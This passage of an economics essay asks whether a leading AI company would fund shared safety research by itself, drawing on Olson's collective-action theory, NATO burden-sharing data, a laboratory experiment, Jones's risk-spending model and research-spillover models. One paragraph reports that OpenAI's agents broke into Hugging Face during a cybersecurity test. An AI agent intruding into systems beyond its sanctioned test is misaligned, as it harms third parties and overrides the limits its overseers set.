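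Income effects reduce this crowding out if the money comes from outside the group. In the earlier example, the companies have budgets of $700 million and $500 million. If an outside funder pays for $90 million of research, the companies are better off, so they cut their own spending by only $60 million and total research rises by $30 million. But if the government raises the $90 million by taxing the two companies $45 million each, they cut their research spending by the full $90 million and the total doesn't change. As in Warr's case, the tax and grant together only move money among contributors.

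The form of the grant matters more than these differences. Suppose that instead of giving a fixed sum, the government pays half the cost of any shared safety research. On the logarithmic curve, the first developer then pays 50 cents for each dollar of research and keeps funding it until the total reaches $800 million rather than $400 million, with the developer and the government each paying half. A fixed grant of $400 million would cost the government the same but leave the total at $400 million, because the first developer would stop paying. According to Faias and colleagues, Liu (2019) showed that small matching grants always make some people better off and nobody worse off, provided that everyone contributes.

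One-for-one crowding out depends on the developer knowing what others will pay for, and on the outside research being the same good as its own. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be one-for-one, smaller or larger. The second condition seems especially doubtful here, because university researchers with public money may work on exploratory questions that the company would never have funded. That work would displace none of the company's spending. Government funding for more of the tests that companies already run would probably displace much more.

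### Evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser used the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) to test the idea that larger members of a group bear a disproportionate share of the burden. All members of this military alliance benefit when it deters an attack, and the theory predicts that the larger ones will spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Using 1964 figures for 14 members, they ranked the countries by national product and by the percentage of it spent on defence. The United States spent 9%, and Luxembourg, the smallest member in the sample, spent 1.7%. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.49, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. For 1960 it was 0.635.

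With only 14 countries, the result depends heavily on individual cases. Without the United States, the 1964 correlation falls to about 0.36, which is too low to be significant in a sample this size. Without Portugal, it rises to about 0.73. Portugal was the second-smallest member but spent 7.7% of its product on defence, and the paper uses its effort to suppress an independence movement in Angola as an example of military spending on a purely national goal. Such spending benefits a country whatever its allies do, so the country has no reason to leave it to them.

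Their best evidence is a comparison within NATO. Members paid for their own forces but split the cost of common supply depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, so each paid only part of the cost of any addition. This resembles the rule under which Olson expected no undersupply. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and 74% of their combined military budgets, but it paid 37% of the cost of these shared facilities. The correlation between a country's national income and the percentage of that income it spent on the facilities was −0.54, so smaller economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on them.

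The authors acknowledge another explanation for part of that reversal. The depots and pipelines were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, so the two cost-sharing systems differed in private benefits as well as in incentives. The 74% is also an imperfect measure of what the United States did for the alliance, because the United States had military commitments elsewhere.

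The theory also did reasonably well outside NATO. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies tended to come closer to paying their full assessments, or to exceed them by more (a correlation of 0.40). Among rich countries, the share of national income given as foreign aid correlated strongly with national income in one data set (0.77). In another, covering 12 countries, the correlation was 0.44, which was not quite significant, and the paper drew no firm conclusion.

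Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, found that Olson's theory could account for much of the variation in NATO members' defence burdens early in the Cold War, but that the link between economic size and burden later became insignificant. He attributed the change to Greece, Turkey and Portugal pursuing more private goods, and to growing cooperation among the other European allies.

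Both explanations are consistent with the theory, which applies to members who act separately to get a purely collective good. *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden-sharing* (Boyer 1990) lists separate action and a purely collective good as two of the four assumptions in the 1966 model. The other two are that an alliance produces only one collective good and that every member is equally efficient at producing it. AI developers don't fit any of the four very well. They talk to each other, much of their safety work improves their own products, there are many kinds of safety research, and some companies are better at it than others. The first two departures should make burdens more even than the five-developer table suggests. Private benefits should also raise supply, for the same reason that Olson and Zeckhauser think some rivalry among allies may be useful: it gives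 each ally its own reason to spend.

### An experiment with privileged groups

Evidence from NATO can show whether large members pay disproportionately, but not what would have happened if no member had been willing to pay alone. Reuben and Riedl (2009), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, compared groups with and without such a member in a laboratory experiment in Amsterdam. The 81 participants played in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool.

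In normal groups, each token in the pool paid 0.5 to every member, so a selfish member would contribute nothing. In privileged groups, each token paid 1.5 to one member and 0.5 to the other two, so the first member did best by contributing everything, whatever the others did. In some groups, members could also punish each other after seeing the contributions. A punishment point cost one token and took three from the person punished.

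| Average per round, in tokens | Normal groups | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group contribution (out of 60), no punishment | 12.6 | 26.0 |
| Group contribution (out of 60), with punishment | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Contribution per low-benefit member, no punishment | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Contribution per low-benefit member, with punishment | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Earnings per low-benefit member, no punishment | 22.1 | 28.5 |
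| Earnings per low-benefit member, with punishment | 23.7 | 24.2 |

Without punishment, the results are close to what Olson would expect. Privileged groups contributed about twice as much as normal groups but less than half of what they could have, and the high-benefit member supplied about two-thirds of the total. The other members contributed no more than people in normal groups did, yet earned more than them. The high-benefit member was exploited only in a relative sense, and still earned 42 tokens a round.

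High-benefit members contributed 17 tokens on average, although they lost half a token for each one they held back. They tended to give less after rounds in which the other two members had given little. Olson thought a large member was unlikely to carry out a threat to hold back in this way, but these members did. Holding back doesn't seem to have worked, since the low-benefit members' contributions fell over the ten rounds.

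Punishment removed privileged groups' advantage. Contributions nearly quadrupled in normal groups but rose by less than half in privileged ones, which ended up lower, though not significantly so. Punished free riders in privileged groups raised their contributions much less than those in normal groups, and high-benefit members punished with little regard for who had given more. High-benefit members' earnings rose to 52 tokens, an increase that was not significant at the 5% level, while the other members of their groups earned significantly less than without punishment.

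Reuben and Riedl think the likely reason is disagreement about what is fair. Contributing is clearly generous when everyone has the same incentives, but when one member profits from its own contribution, the others can see it as selfish and feel they owe nothing in return. Smaller AI companies might well see safety research that a market leader publishes to protect its own business the same way. If so, criticism from the leader would be a poor way to get them to contribute.

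The experiment had only six to eight groups for each version of the game, and the average payment was about €14. It was also an easy test of Olson's theory in one respect, because the high-benefit member's best choice was to contribute everything, whereas a developer on either of the benefit curves above would choose to stop before that point.

The value of the pool also depends on the total number of tokens, whoever contributes them. According to the paper, privileged groups should do much better when only the largest single contribution counts, as when one company's successful test is enough for everyone. That is right for a test of fixed size, and a developer that pays for it supplies the amount that is best for the group. If spending more could make the test more reliable, a developer with a 40% share would still stop improving it too soon for the group.

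## How much of a catastrophe's cost an AI company would bear

The examples so far gave the first developer an invented 40% share of the five developers' combined gain. Premise 2, that one developer has a large share, may well be true of the industry's gain. But it is false of humanity's gain from avoiding a catastrophe, because any one developer's share of that is several orders of magnitude too small. A company could therefore be willing to fund all the safety research the argument requires and still supply only a tiny part of what would be best for everyone.

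### One company's stake in dollars

If a catastrophe would wipe out a company, research that makes it less likely is worth roughly the company's market value multiplied by the reduction in probability. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so research that cut the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would have been worth about $850 million to its shareholders.

The figures have since risen. OpenAI has closed the first part of a funding round at a value of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put its market value at about $1.63 trillion on December 3. The same research would now be worth about $1.25 billion to OpenAI and $1.63 billion to Anthropic.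 Either company would gain even if it paid the full cost of a $300 million project with this effect, so premise 3 looks fairly safe for a project of that kind. Each might wait for the other to pay, but in the random equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma the project would go unfunded only about 4% of the time.

These stakes are rough estimates. Anthropic's shares rose 65% between November 25, when they touched $73.85, and December 3, so its stake would have been about $1 billion a week earlier. The stake would be larger if the valuation counted all of the company's shares, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* does, which implies about $2.2 trillion at the December price. The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk matters more than either correction, because nobody knows how much a given project reduces the risk. If the $300 million bought a reduction of 0.01 points, Anthropic's stake would be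 $163 million and it would not pay for the project.

Each company's share of the industry's gain depends on which companies count as the industry. If only Anthropic and OpenAI count, Anthropic has 57% and OpenAI 43%. Adding SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June at $1.77 trillion, changes the shares to 35% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 38% for SpaceX, although much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites. In an extinction, Google's parent company would also lose its search business, and every other company would lose whatever it had. Anthropic's own gain from paying for the project is the same however the industry is defined.

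### The same stake as a share of humanity's loss

US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that figure, a catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people would cost $82 quadrillion, and cutting its risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $82 trillion. At its March valuation, OpenAI would have borne about 0.001% of the total loss. Anthropic would now bear about 0.002%.

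The $10 million figure reflects what Americans will pay to avoid small risks. People with less money would pay less, but that doesn't mean their lives matter less. The conclusion doesn't depend much on this figure, though. At $1 million per life Anthropic's share is 0.02%, and at $100,000 it is 0.2%. Its share would reach the 40% in the earlier example only if a life were worth about $500. Counting people not yet born would make the share smaller.

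How much research Anthropic would fund alone depends on the benefit curve. On the logarithmic curve, a lone payer funds a fraction of the optimal amount equal to its share of the benefit, so Anthropic would fund 0.002% of the research that would be best for humanity. On the square-root curve, it would fund less than a billionth. But neither curve was designed for a risk that can't fall below zero, and a curve that allows for this gives less extreme results.

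### Jones's estimates of worthwhile spending

The economist Charles Jones built such a curve to ask what society as a whole should spend. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a representative American divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives after about ten years. At the best level of spending,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

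where s is the fraction of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage fall in the risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million and annual consumption of $56,000 make v about 180. With what Jones considers cautious values for the other two, 0.01 and 1%, the product is 1.8%, so spending a little under 2% of national income could be worthwhile.

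The full model lets η and δ change with spending x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can eliminate, and α sets how quickly spending eliminates it. Each additional dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining eliminable risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is eliminable, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the eliminable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

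| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is eliminable | 5.9 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count as much as one present population | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, such as a risk between 0 and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations where it was zero fell to 13%.

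The ranges are assumptions, and no data support the one for effectiveness. Spreading probability evenly across a range is also a choice, so the 65% is not the chance that spending 1% of GDP would be right. The model takes the development of AI as given, so it leaves out slowing AI down as a way to reduce the risk. "Mitigation" also covers more than research. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

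Even so, his estimates are far larger than any company's stake. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, while removing the entire 1% risk would be worth about $16 billion to Anthropic, once. Jones makes the same point in general terms when he says the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on others that the companies don't pay for. He raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

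### What a company would spend on Jones's curve

The same curve can show what one company would do out of self-interest, if the value at risk is its market value instead of people's lives. Let R be the eliminable risk, V what the payer stands to lose, and h the spending that halves R. The payer's best spending is

x = (h/ln 2) × ln(ln 2 × R × V/h)

or zero if that is negative. With Jones's baseline, h is a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, and the first dollar Anthropic spent would bring it about 0.02 cents, so it would spend nothing. It would start to pay only if about $5.6 billion were enough to halve the eliminable risk, which is some 5,000 times cheaper than Jones assumes.

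Shared safety research might be that cheap. Nobody has tried spending a year's GDP on it, and a few good ideas could matter more than a large budget. The table keeps R at 0.5% and compares Anthropic, which has $1.63 trillion at stake, with a world that values each of its 8.2 billion lives at $10 million.

| Cost of halving the eliminable risk | Anthropic would spend | Eliminable risk this removes | Best spending for the world | Anthropic's spending as a share of that |
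|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.6 billion | 98% | $2.1 billion | 27% |
| $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 82% | $18 billion | 14% |
| $5 billion | $0.9 billion | 11% | $79 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0 | 0 | $148 billion | 0 |

Anthropic's share of the loss is 0.002% in every row, yet depending on the row it might supply more than a quarter of the best amount or nothing. The case for relying on a privileged group is strongest when research is cheap, because the company then removes most of the risk for its own reasons. The value placed on a life also matters much less on this curve. At $1 million per life, the best spending in the second row falls from $18 billion to about $15 billion, whereas on the logarithmic curve it would fall by nine-tenths.

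Even in that row, the shortfall is serious. Anthropic leaves 18% of the eliminable risk in place, which is about a 0.09% chance that everyone dies, or about 7 million deaths on average. The world could prevent nearly all of them for another $16 billion, or a little over $2,000 per life.

### Disasters that the company survives, or could pay for

Most disasters would be smaller than extinction, and a company could bear anywhere from none to all of their cost. If courts traced 10,000 deaths to a company's model and made it pay $10 million for each, it would bear the full $100 billion. If someone used the model to help plan an attack and investigators never found out, the company might bear almost none of the cost.

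A company can't pay damages beyond what it has, and its shareholders can lose only their shares, a rule known as limited liability. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the resulting judgment-proof problem, in which a party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. At $10 million per life, Anthropic's entire market value would cover about 163,000 deaths. In practice the limit would be much lower, because most of that value consists of future profits that a disaster would put in doubt. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its share sale, which Anthropic (2026) priced at $83 a share, raised about $79 billion more before fees. Together that would cover about 21,000 deaths.

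This skews the kind of research a company would pay for, as well as the amount. Suppose a project would halve the death toll of an accident from 2 million to 1 million. At $10 million per life, it would prevent $10 trillion of harm, but the company would gain nothing because it would be bankrupt either way. A project that halved the chance of the accident would be worth a great deal to the company. We should therefore expect self-interested companies to fund more research on preventing disasters than on containing them, even where containing them would save more lives per dollar.

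Insurance would not cover all the costs that a company could not pay itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus (the document a company must file before selling shares to the public) that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a firm may also take less care if it expects a government bailout. The paper concludes that lawmakers should require insurance for catastrophic risks. Its author works for a company in the AI insurance business, though that company did not fund the research.

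### When one company's accident hurts the others

An accident could also hurt AI companies that had nothing to do with it. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" even if its own models were not to blame. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares such an event to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry.

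An accident that damages the whole industry's reputation fits Olson's theory best, because the developers bear most of the loss and none of them can avoid it. Even if such an accident took only 10% off every developer's value, cutting its probability by one percentage point would be worth $1.63 billion to Anthropic, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Accidents on this scale are surely more likely than extinction, so they may account for more of a company's willingness to pay for safety research.

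A recent OpenAI funding round gives some idea of how much politics can move these valuations. The company first sought money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion, 11% less, after technology shares fell. Hindustan Times attributes the change in mood partly to the US midterm elections, which made new obstacles to building data centres more likely, and partly to worries about the industry's spending. So regulation may account for only part of the 11%.

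The best-known accident so far is fairly weak evidence that the whole industry is punished for one company's accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI suffered the clearest consequences. It paused some of its training for two weeks, and Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company. Reuters reported the same month that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, which would affect the whole industry, but according to Axios that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Two months after the break-in, investors were still willing to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. But an intrusion into one company's systems is a mild accident, and one that killed people could have very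 different effects.

Developers lose from strict regulation whether or not it benefits the public, so they could spend part of what they would pay to avoid it on lobbying, or on preventing the accidents most likely to make the news.

### Why a company may act on less than its stake

Everything so far assumes that managers act on the full stake. Several things could make them act on less.

The share price gives managers little reason to care about extinction in particular. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds "perform identically". The same is true of every other investment, so a company that lowers the risk of extinction makes all investments slightly safer and gives investors no reason to prefer its own shares. Managers whose pay depends on beating the rest of the market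 would therefore get no credit for lowering that risk, but they would get credit for preventing an accident that hurt only AI companies.

A company's market value is already a sum of expected profits, discounted so that later money counts for less. Discounting it again for a distant catastrophe would count the same thing twice. Timing matters only because the company still earns its profits from the years before the catastrophe. If a company paid out equal profits every year and its owners discounted at 8.5%, about the yield that thezvi gives for Anthropic's junior debt, 44% of its value would come from profits more than ten years away and 9% from profits more than thirty years away. Anthropic's largest profits are probably still to come, so it would lose more than 44% of its value in a catastrophe ten years away. Jones discounts at about 1% a year, which makes society much more patient than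 such owners.

Managers may also think that the risk is small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that overconfidence will be common in a young industry full of start-ups. People who think AI is very dangerous are also less likely to found a company that builds it. But Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If he is right, research that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth between $16 billion and $41 billion to his shareholders. If a company run on that belief still didn't spend heavily on such research, the most likely reason would be doubt that its own work would change the odds much, especially if a rival might cause the catastrophe anyway.

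### Founders, staff and missions

The people who run these companies would also die in an extinction, and limited liability doesn't protect them from that. But in money terms, this adds little to the company's stake. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of their deaths by 0.1 percentage points is worth $53 million, or about 3% of the company's stake. Each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth over $28 billion at the December price, so the same cut is worth at least $28 million to each of them as an investor, compared with $10,000 for the lower risk of their own death. Rich people would pay more than $10 million for their lives, but even at Jones's ratio, which values a life at 180 years of consumption, the cut would be worth $1.8 million to someone who spends $10 million a year.

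Fear of death may still influence decisions more than this arithmetic implies. But everyone shares that fear, including staff at every rival company, so a company could still free ride on research that others fund, as it could with any other reason for wanting the research.

Concern for other people could change the result far more. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, and it gives its mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If a company with Anthropic's market value would pay $200 to save a stranger's life, its stake in preventing extinction would double, because there are 8.2 billion strangers. If it would pay $10,000, its stake would be about 50 times larger than if it cared only about profit. Because the company bears so little of the loss itself, even weak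 concern for everyone else would outweigh its financial motive.

Whether the companies act on such a concern depends partly on who controls them. At Anthropic, a single special share gives the co-founders as a group 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, according to thezvi, while their holdings come to about 9% of the company's value. A dollar that Anthropic spends on research for everyone therefore costs them about nine cents, and the other shareholders can't easily stop them. A non-profit has controlled OpenAI's business since OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. The non-profit kept that control in an October 2025 restructuring, when it became the OpenAI Foundation, and it could in principle also choose to fund research for everyone.

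There are also signs that Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety is limited. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors, but thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not slow the development of its models unless the rest of the industry does too. But thezvi also suspects that the company is playing down, in a document for investors, how much it would pay for safety. Slowing down would cost Anthropic far more than funding shared research, so its refusal to slow down alone is weak evidence of whether it would pay for the research.

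Olson would probably have left such motives out. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, he assumes that a corporation exists for its stockholders, and he says in a footnote that his theory can be extended to philanthropic organisations but is "not particularly useful" for studying them. He also thought that altruism strong enough to make a group serve its common interest was possible but rarely important in practice. A company controlled by people with a public mission is hard to classify as either a stockholders' corporation or a philanthropic organisation.

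What the privileged-group argument predicts depends on why a company funds shared research. If the motive is profit, the amount depends on the company's stake, and a new market leader with the same stake should fund about as much. If the motive is the founders' convictions, the amount depends on who they are and how much money they control, and it could fall sharply when another company takes the lead, even if the industry is just as concentrated.

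## When sharing safety research also helps competitors

A company whose stake exceeds the cost of a project gains by paying for it, but it may lose by publishing the results. Publication can improve rivals' products as well as their safety, and the company loses money if customers then leave. Premise 4 of the privileged-group argument is that this loss is smaller than what the company gains from the release. That is probably true of only some kinds of safety research.

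### Inclusive and exclusive goods

Olson noticed that some groups want fewer members and others want more. Firms in a market would like their rivals to leave, while a lobbying organisation nearly always welcomes new members and sometimes tries to make joining compulsory. He traced the difference to the kind of good involved. If an industry raises its price by cutting output, customers will buy only so many units at that price, so one firm's extra sales are another's losses. He called the higher price an exclusive collective good. A tax cut for the industry is an inclusive one, because a new firm can benefit from it without reducing anyone else's benefit.

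The same firms can therefore form either kind of group, depending on what they seek. Manufacturers that would like to see each other go bankrupt will still lobby together for a tariff. Olson found the same ambivalence in labour unions, which sometimes preach working-class solidarity while setting apprenticeship rules that keep workers out of particular trades.

Safety research can give AI developers both inclusive and exclusive benefits. A lower chance of catastrophe is inclusive, since Google's survival takes nothing away from OpenAI. Customers are closer to an exclusive good. A business that switches to Claude because it makes fewer mistakes will often stop paying for ChatGPT, although better models also bring in new customers. If a developer publishes a training method that makes models both less dangerous and more reliable, it gives its rivals both kinds of benefit.

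### A stricter test for sharing

The first developer in the five-developer example has a stake of $400 million in a project that costs $300 million, so it passes Olson's test with $100 million to spare. Suppose publishing the results also reveals know-how that rivals can use to improve their products, and the first developer loses $150 million in profits as a result. It would now lose $50 million by paying for the project and publishing the results, so the group's members share nothing even though the group passes Olson's test.

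Write Lᵢ for the competitive advantage that a developer gives up by releasing its results. It gains by funding and releasing the research only if

Vᵢ > C + Lᵢ

or, in terms of its share, Fᵢ > (C + Lᵢ)/V. In the example, the threshold rises from 30% to 45%, which is above the first developer's 40%.

Unlike the cost of the research, the $150 million mostly moves from the first developer to the other four, or to customers if competition pushes prices down. The project is still worth $700 million more to the five developers than it costs. The other four could pay the first developer a little over $50 million to publish and leave all five better off, but they would need an agreement to do this.

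A developer that passes the stricter test may still do the research and keep the results private. It would then lose only the part of its stake that depends on rivals' models, so releasing the results pays only if that part exceeds the advantage it would lose by sharing them. In the table, the stake stays at $400 million and the cost at $300 million.

| Part of the stake that depends on rivals' models | Advantage lost by releasing | Net gain if it keeps the results | Net gain if it releases them | Best choice |
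|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $150 million | −$100 million | −$50 million | No research |
| $200 million | $50 million | −$100 million | $50 million | Research and release |
| $40 million | $150 million | $60 million | −$50 million | Research in secret |
| $40 million | $50 million | $60 million | $50 million | Research in secret |

In the second row, the developer would not do the research for its own models alone, and pays for it only because rivals can use it too. In the last row, it passes the stricter test but keeps the results secret, because secrecy is worth $10 million more than sharing.

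For the largest companies, losing a competitive advantage probably matters more than the cost of the research. The 0.1-point cut in extinction risk considered earlier is worth 0.1% of Anthropic's value, and a $300 million project costs only about 0.02% of it. But if publication cost Anthropic 0.1% of its value in lost business, that would cancel the benefit. Nobody could detect a loss that small in such a volatile share price, so managers deciding whether to publish would have to guess.

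### How much advantage a release gives up

A standard model of research between competitors gives a rough answer. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, consider two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. An amount of research x lowers the firm's own unit cost by x, and a fraction β of it leaks, lowering the rival's unit cost by βx. If the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, and the unit cost before any research is A, then firm i produces

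qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

Its profit before research spending is proportional to the square of this amount. The last term shows that the rival's research hurts a firm if less than half of it leaks and helps if more than half does.

In the middle term, each unit of a firm's research adds 2 to the bracket if none of it leaks and 1 if all of it leaks. A firm that publishes a small product improvement therefore loses about half of its gain from that improvement. By the same algebra, a publisher among n identical firms keeps 1/n of the gain, so one of five equal developers would keep about a fifth.

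Leakage also affects how much research firms do. The table uses invented values of 100 for a − A and 4 for bγ, where the cost of research is γx²/2.

| Fraction that leaks | Research per firm if each decides alone | Research per firm if they decide together | Research per firm that is best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 5.9 | 14.3 |
| Half | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| All | 6.3 | 14.3 | 50.0 |

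When all research leaks to the rival, each firm does half as much as when none leaks. But each firm also benefits from its rival's research, so unit costs fall by 12.5 in both cases, and each firm spends only a quarter as much on research when everything leaks. Free riding is therefore less harmful here than the fall in research suggests, though the firms still do only an eighth of the research that would be best for society.

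In the third column, the firms choose research to maximise their combined profit but still compete for customers. If more than half of the research leaks, they do more research than they would if each chose separately, because each unit helps the other firm on balance. If less than half leaks, they agree to do less, because research mainly takes customers from the other firm.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial", and it covers research that cuts production costs, not research that prevents disasters. The firms also can't choose how much leaks. In an erratum to the paper, which corrected a ranking for small spillovers, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested what might determine the fraction. They expected generic research to leak more than applied development, and research to leak more when firms sell standardised products.

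By both criteria, a lot of AI safety research is likely to leak to competitors, because much of it is basic and the leading models are fairly similar. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds. If rivals would soon learn of a method anyway, a company gives up only a short head start by publishing it. But the same leakage gives the company less reason to develop methods that improve its products.

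### What a developer gains when rivals use its method

If a rival's model could cause the catastrophe, a developer that keeps a safety method secret is still at risk. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 0.2% chance of causing human extinction, and a new method would halve that chance. If only its inventor uses the method, the total risk falls from about 1% to 0.9%. If all five use it, the risk falls to about 0.5%, and four-fifths of the inventor's benefit comes from making its rivals' models safer. If Anthropic were the inventor, the method would be worth about $1.6 billion to it as a secret and about $8.1 billion if everyone used it. Anthropic would gain from releasing the method unless doing so lost it more than $6.5 billion of business, or 0.4% of its value.

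With n equal developers, the fraction of the stake that depends on rivals is (n − 1)/n. In the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin market, a publisher also loses (n − 1)/n of a product improvement's value. The number of developers therefore cancels out, and a developer should release a method if the method is worth more to it as protection, with everyone using it, than it would add to its profits as a trade secret.

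That rule assumes that all developers are equally dangerous and would all adopt the method, and both assumptions are doubtful. If only the most advanced models could cause a catastrophe, a developer far ahead of its rivals would gain almost nothing by making their models safer. It would have a reason to publish once they caught up, but losing an advantage would also hurt most then. A careful leader with reckless rivals close behind would get more than four-fifths of its benefit from the method's use in their models.

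Rival states have sometimes shared safety technology for this reason. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides saw a clear benefit in avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. The United States therefore gained a lot from its rival's adoption and gave up very little. Few AI training methods will be so easy to separate from the rest of a company's know-how.

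The shared danger also has to be large enough to outweigh the rewards of competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. Racing can continue indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. That result concerns speed, but a developer that thought the shared risk was small would also have little reason to give rivals a useful method.

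#### Whether rivals would adopt it

Rivals won't always use a method that has been published. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the performance a developer gives up and the extra work it does for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low safety tax. Its method mixes synthetic data into a model's training set, needs no new algorithms, and appears to affect general capabilities only marginally.

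This complicates premise 4. Rivals will most readily adopt a method that improves their products, but that is also the kind its inventor loses most by sharing. An inventor loses nothing by publishing a method that makes products worse, but rivals have little reason to use it. The best candidates for sharing are methods that are cheap to adopt and leave performance roughly unchanged.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the safety tax. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Leaving out constants, performance is p = Y^κ and safety is s = Z^α/p^θ, where Y and Z are the computing power used for each. The probability that the developer causes no disaster is s/(1 + s). θ measures the safety tax, so when θ is high, a more capable model is much harder to make safe. Developers with better relative performance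 are more likely to win a fixed prize. If a disaster happens, nobody wins the prize and every developer suffers a loss. In the main version of the model any developer can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

The authors used a computer to find the equilibrium for two developers and tested how it changed with the price of computing power:

- If the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when θ > α/κ. When α and κ are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling all spending on computing power lowers s by 29%, so making it more expensive helps. When θ is 0.5, doubling it raises s by 19%.
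- A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the other can no longer compete and the subsidised one can afford to concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The result depends on the prize being fixed.
- If one developer is better at turning computing power into performance and either can cause a disaster, a moderate subsidy should go to the weaker one when the tax is low and to the stronger one when it is high.
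- If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree enough about how hard safety is, it is better to subsidise the one who thinks it is harder. If they disagree only a little, this may not hold.

These results come from testing many combinations of values, not from proofs. An appendix also reports that subsidising the developer that would suffer more from a disaster is often worse than subsidising its rival, because the rival then cuts corners to keep up.

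Jensen and colleagues don't model published research, which would reduce the computing power every developer needs for safety. But their results suggest that a developer can't assume its rivals' behaviour will stay the same. A rival that receives a more efficient safety method could spend some of the computing power it saves on performance, and would then end up less safe than the method alone would make it. The $8.1 billion in the example above is therefore probably too high, even if all five developers adopt the method.

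### Which kinds of research help a rival's product

Of the kinds of safety research a company might share, tests for dangerous abilities probably help rivals improve their products the least. A better way to check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen doesn't sell more subscriptions. An exception is a test that mostly measures general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) that are highly correlated with general capabilities. Publishing one of these gives rivals another target for improving their products. It may also add little safety, since, according to the paper, the property it measures is likely to improve anyway as models become more capable.

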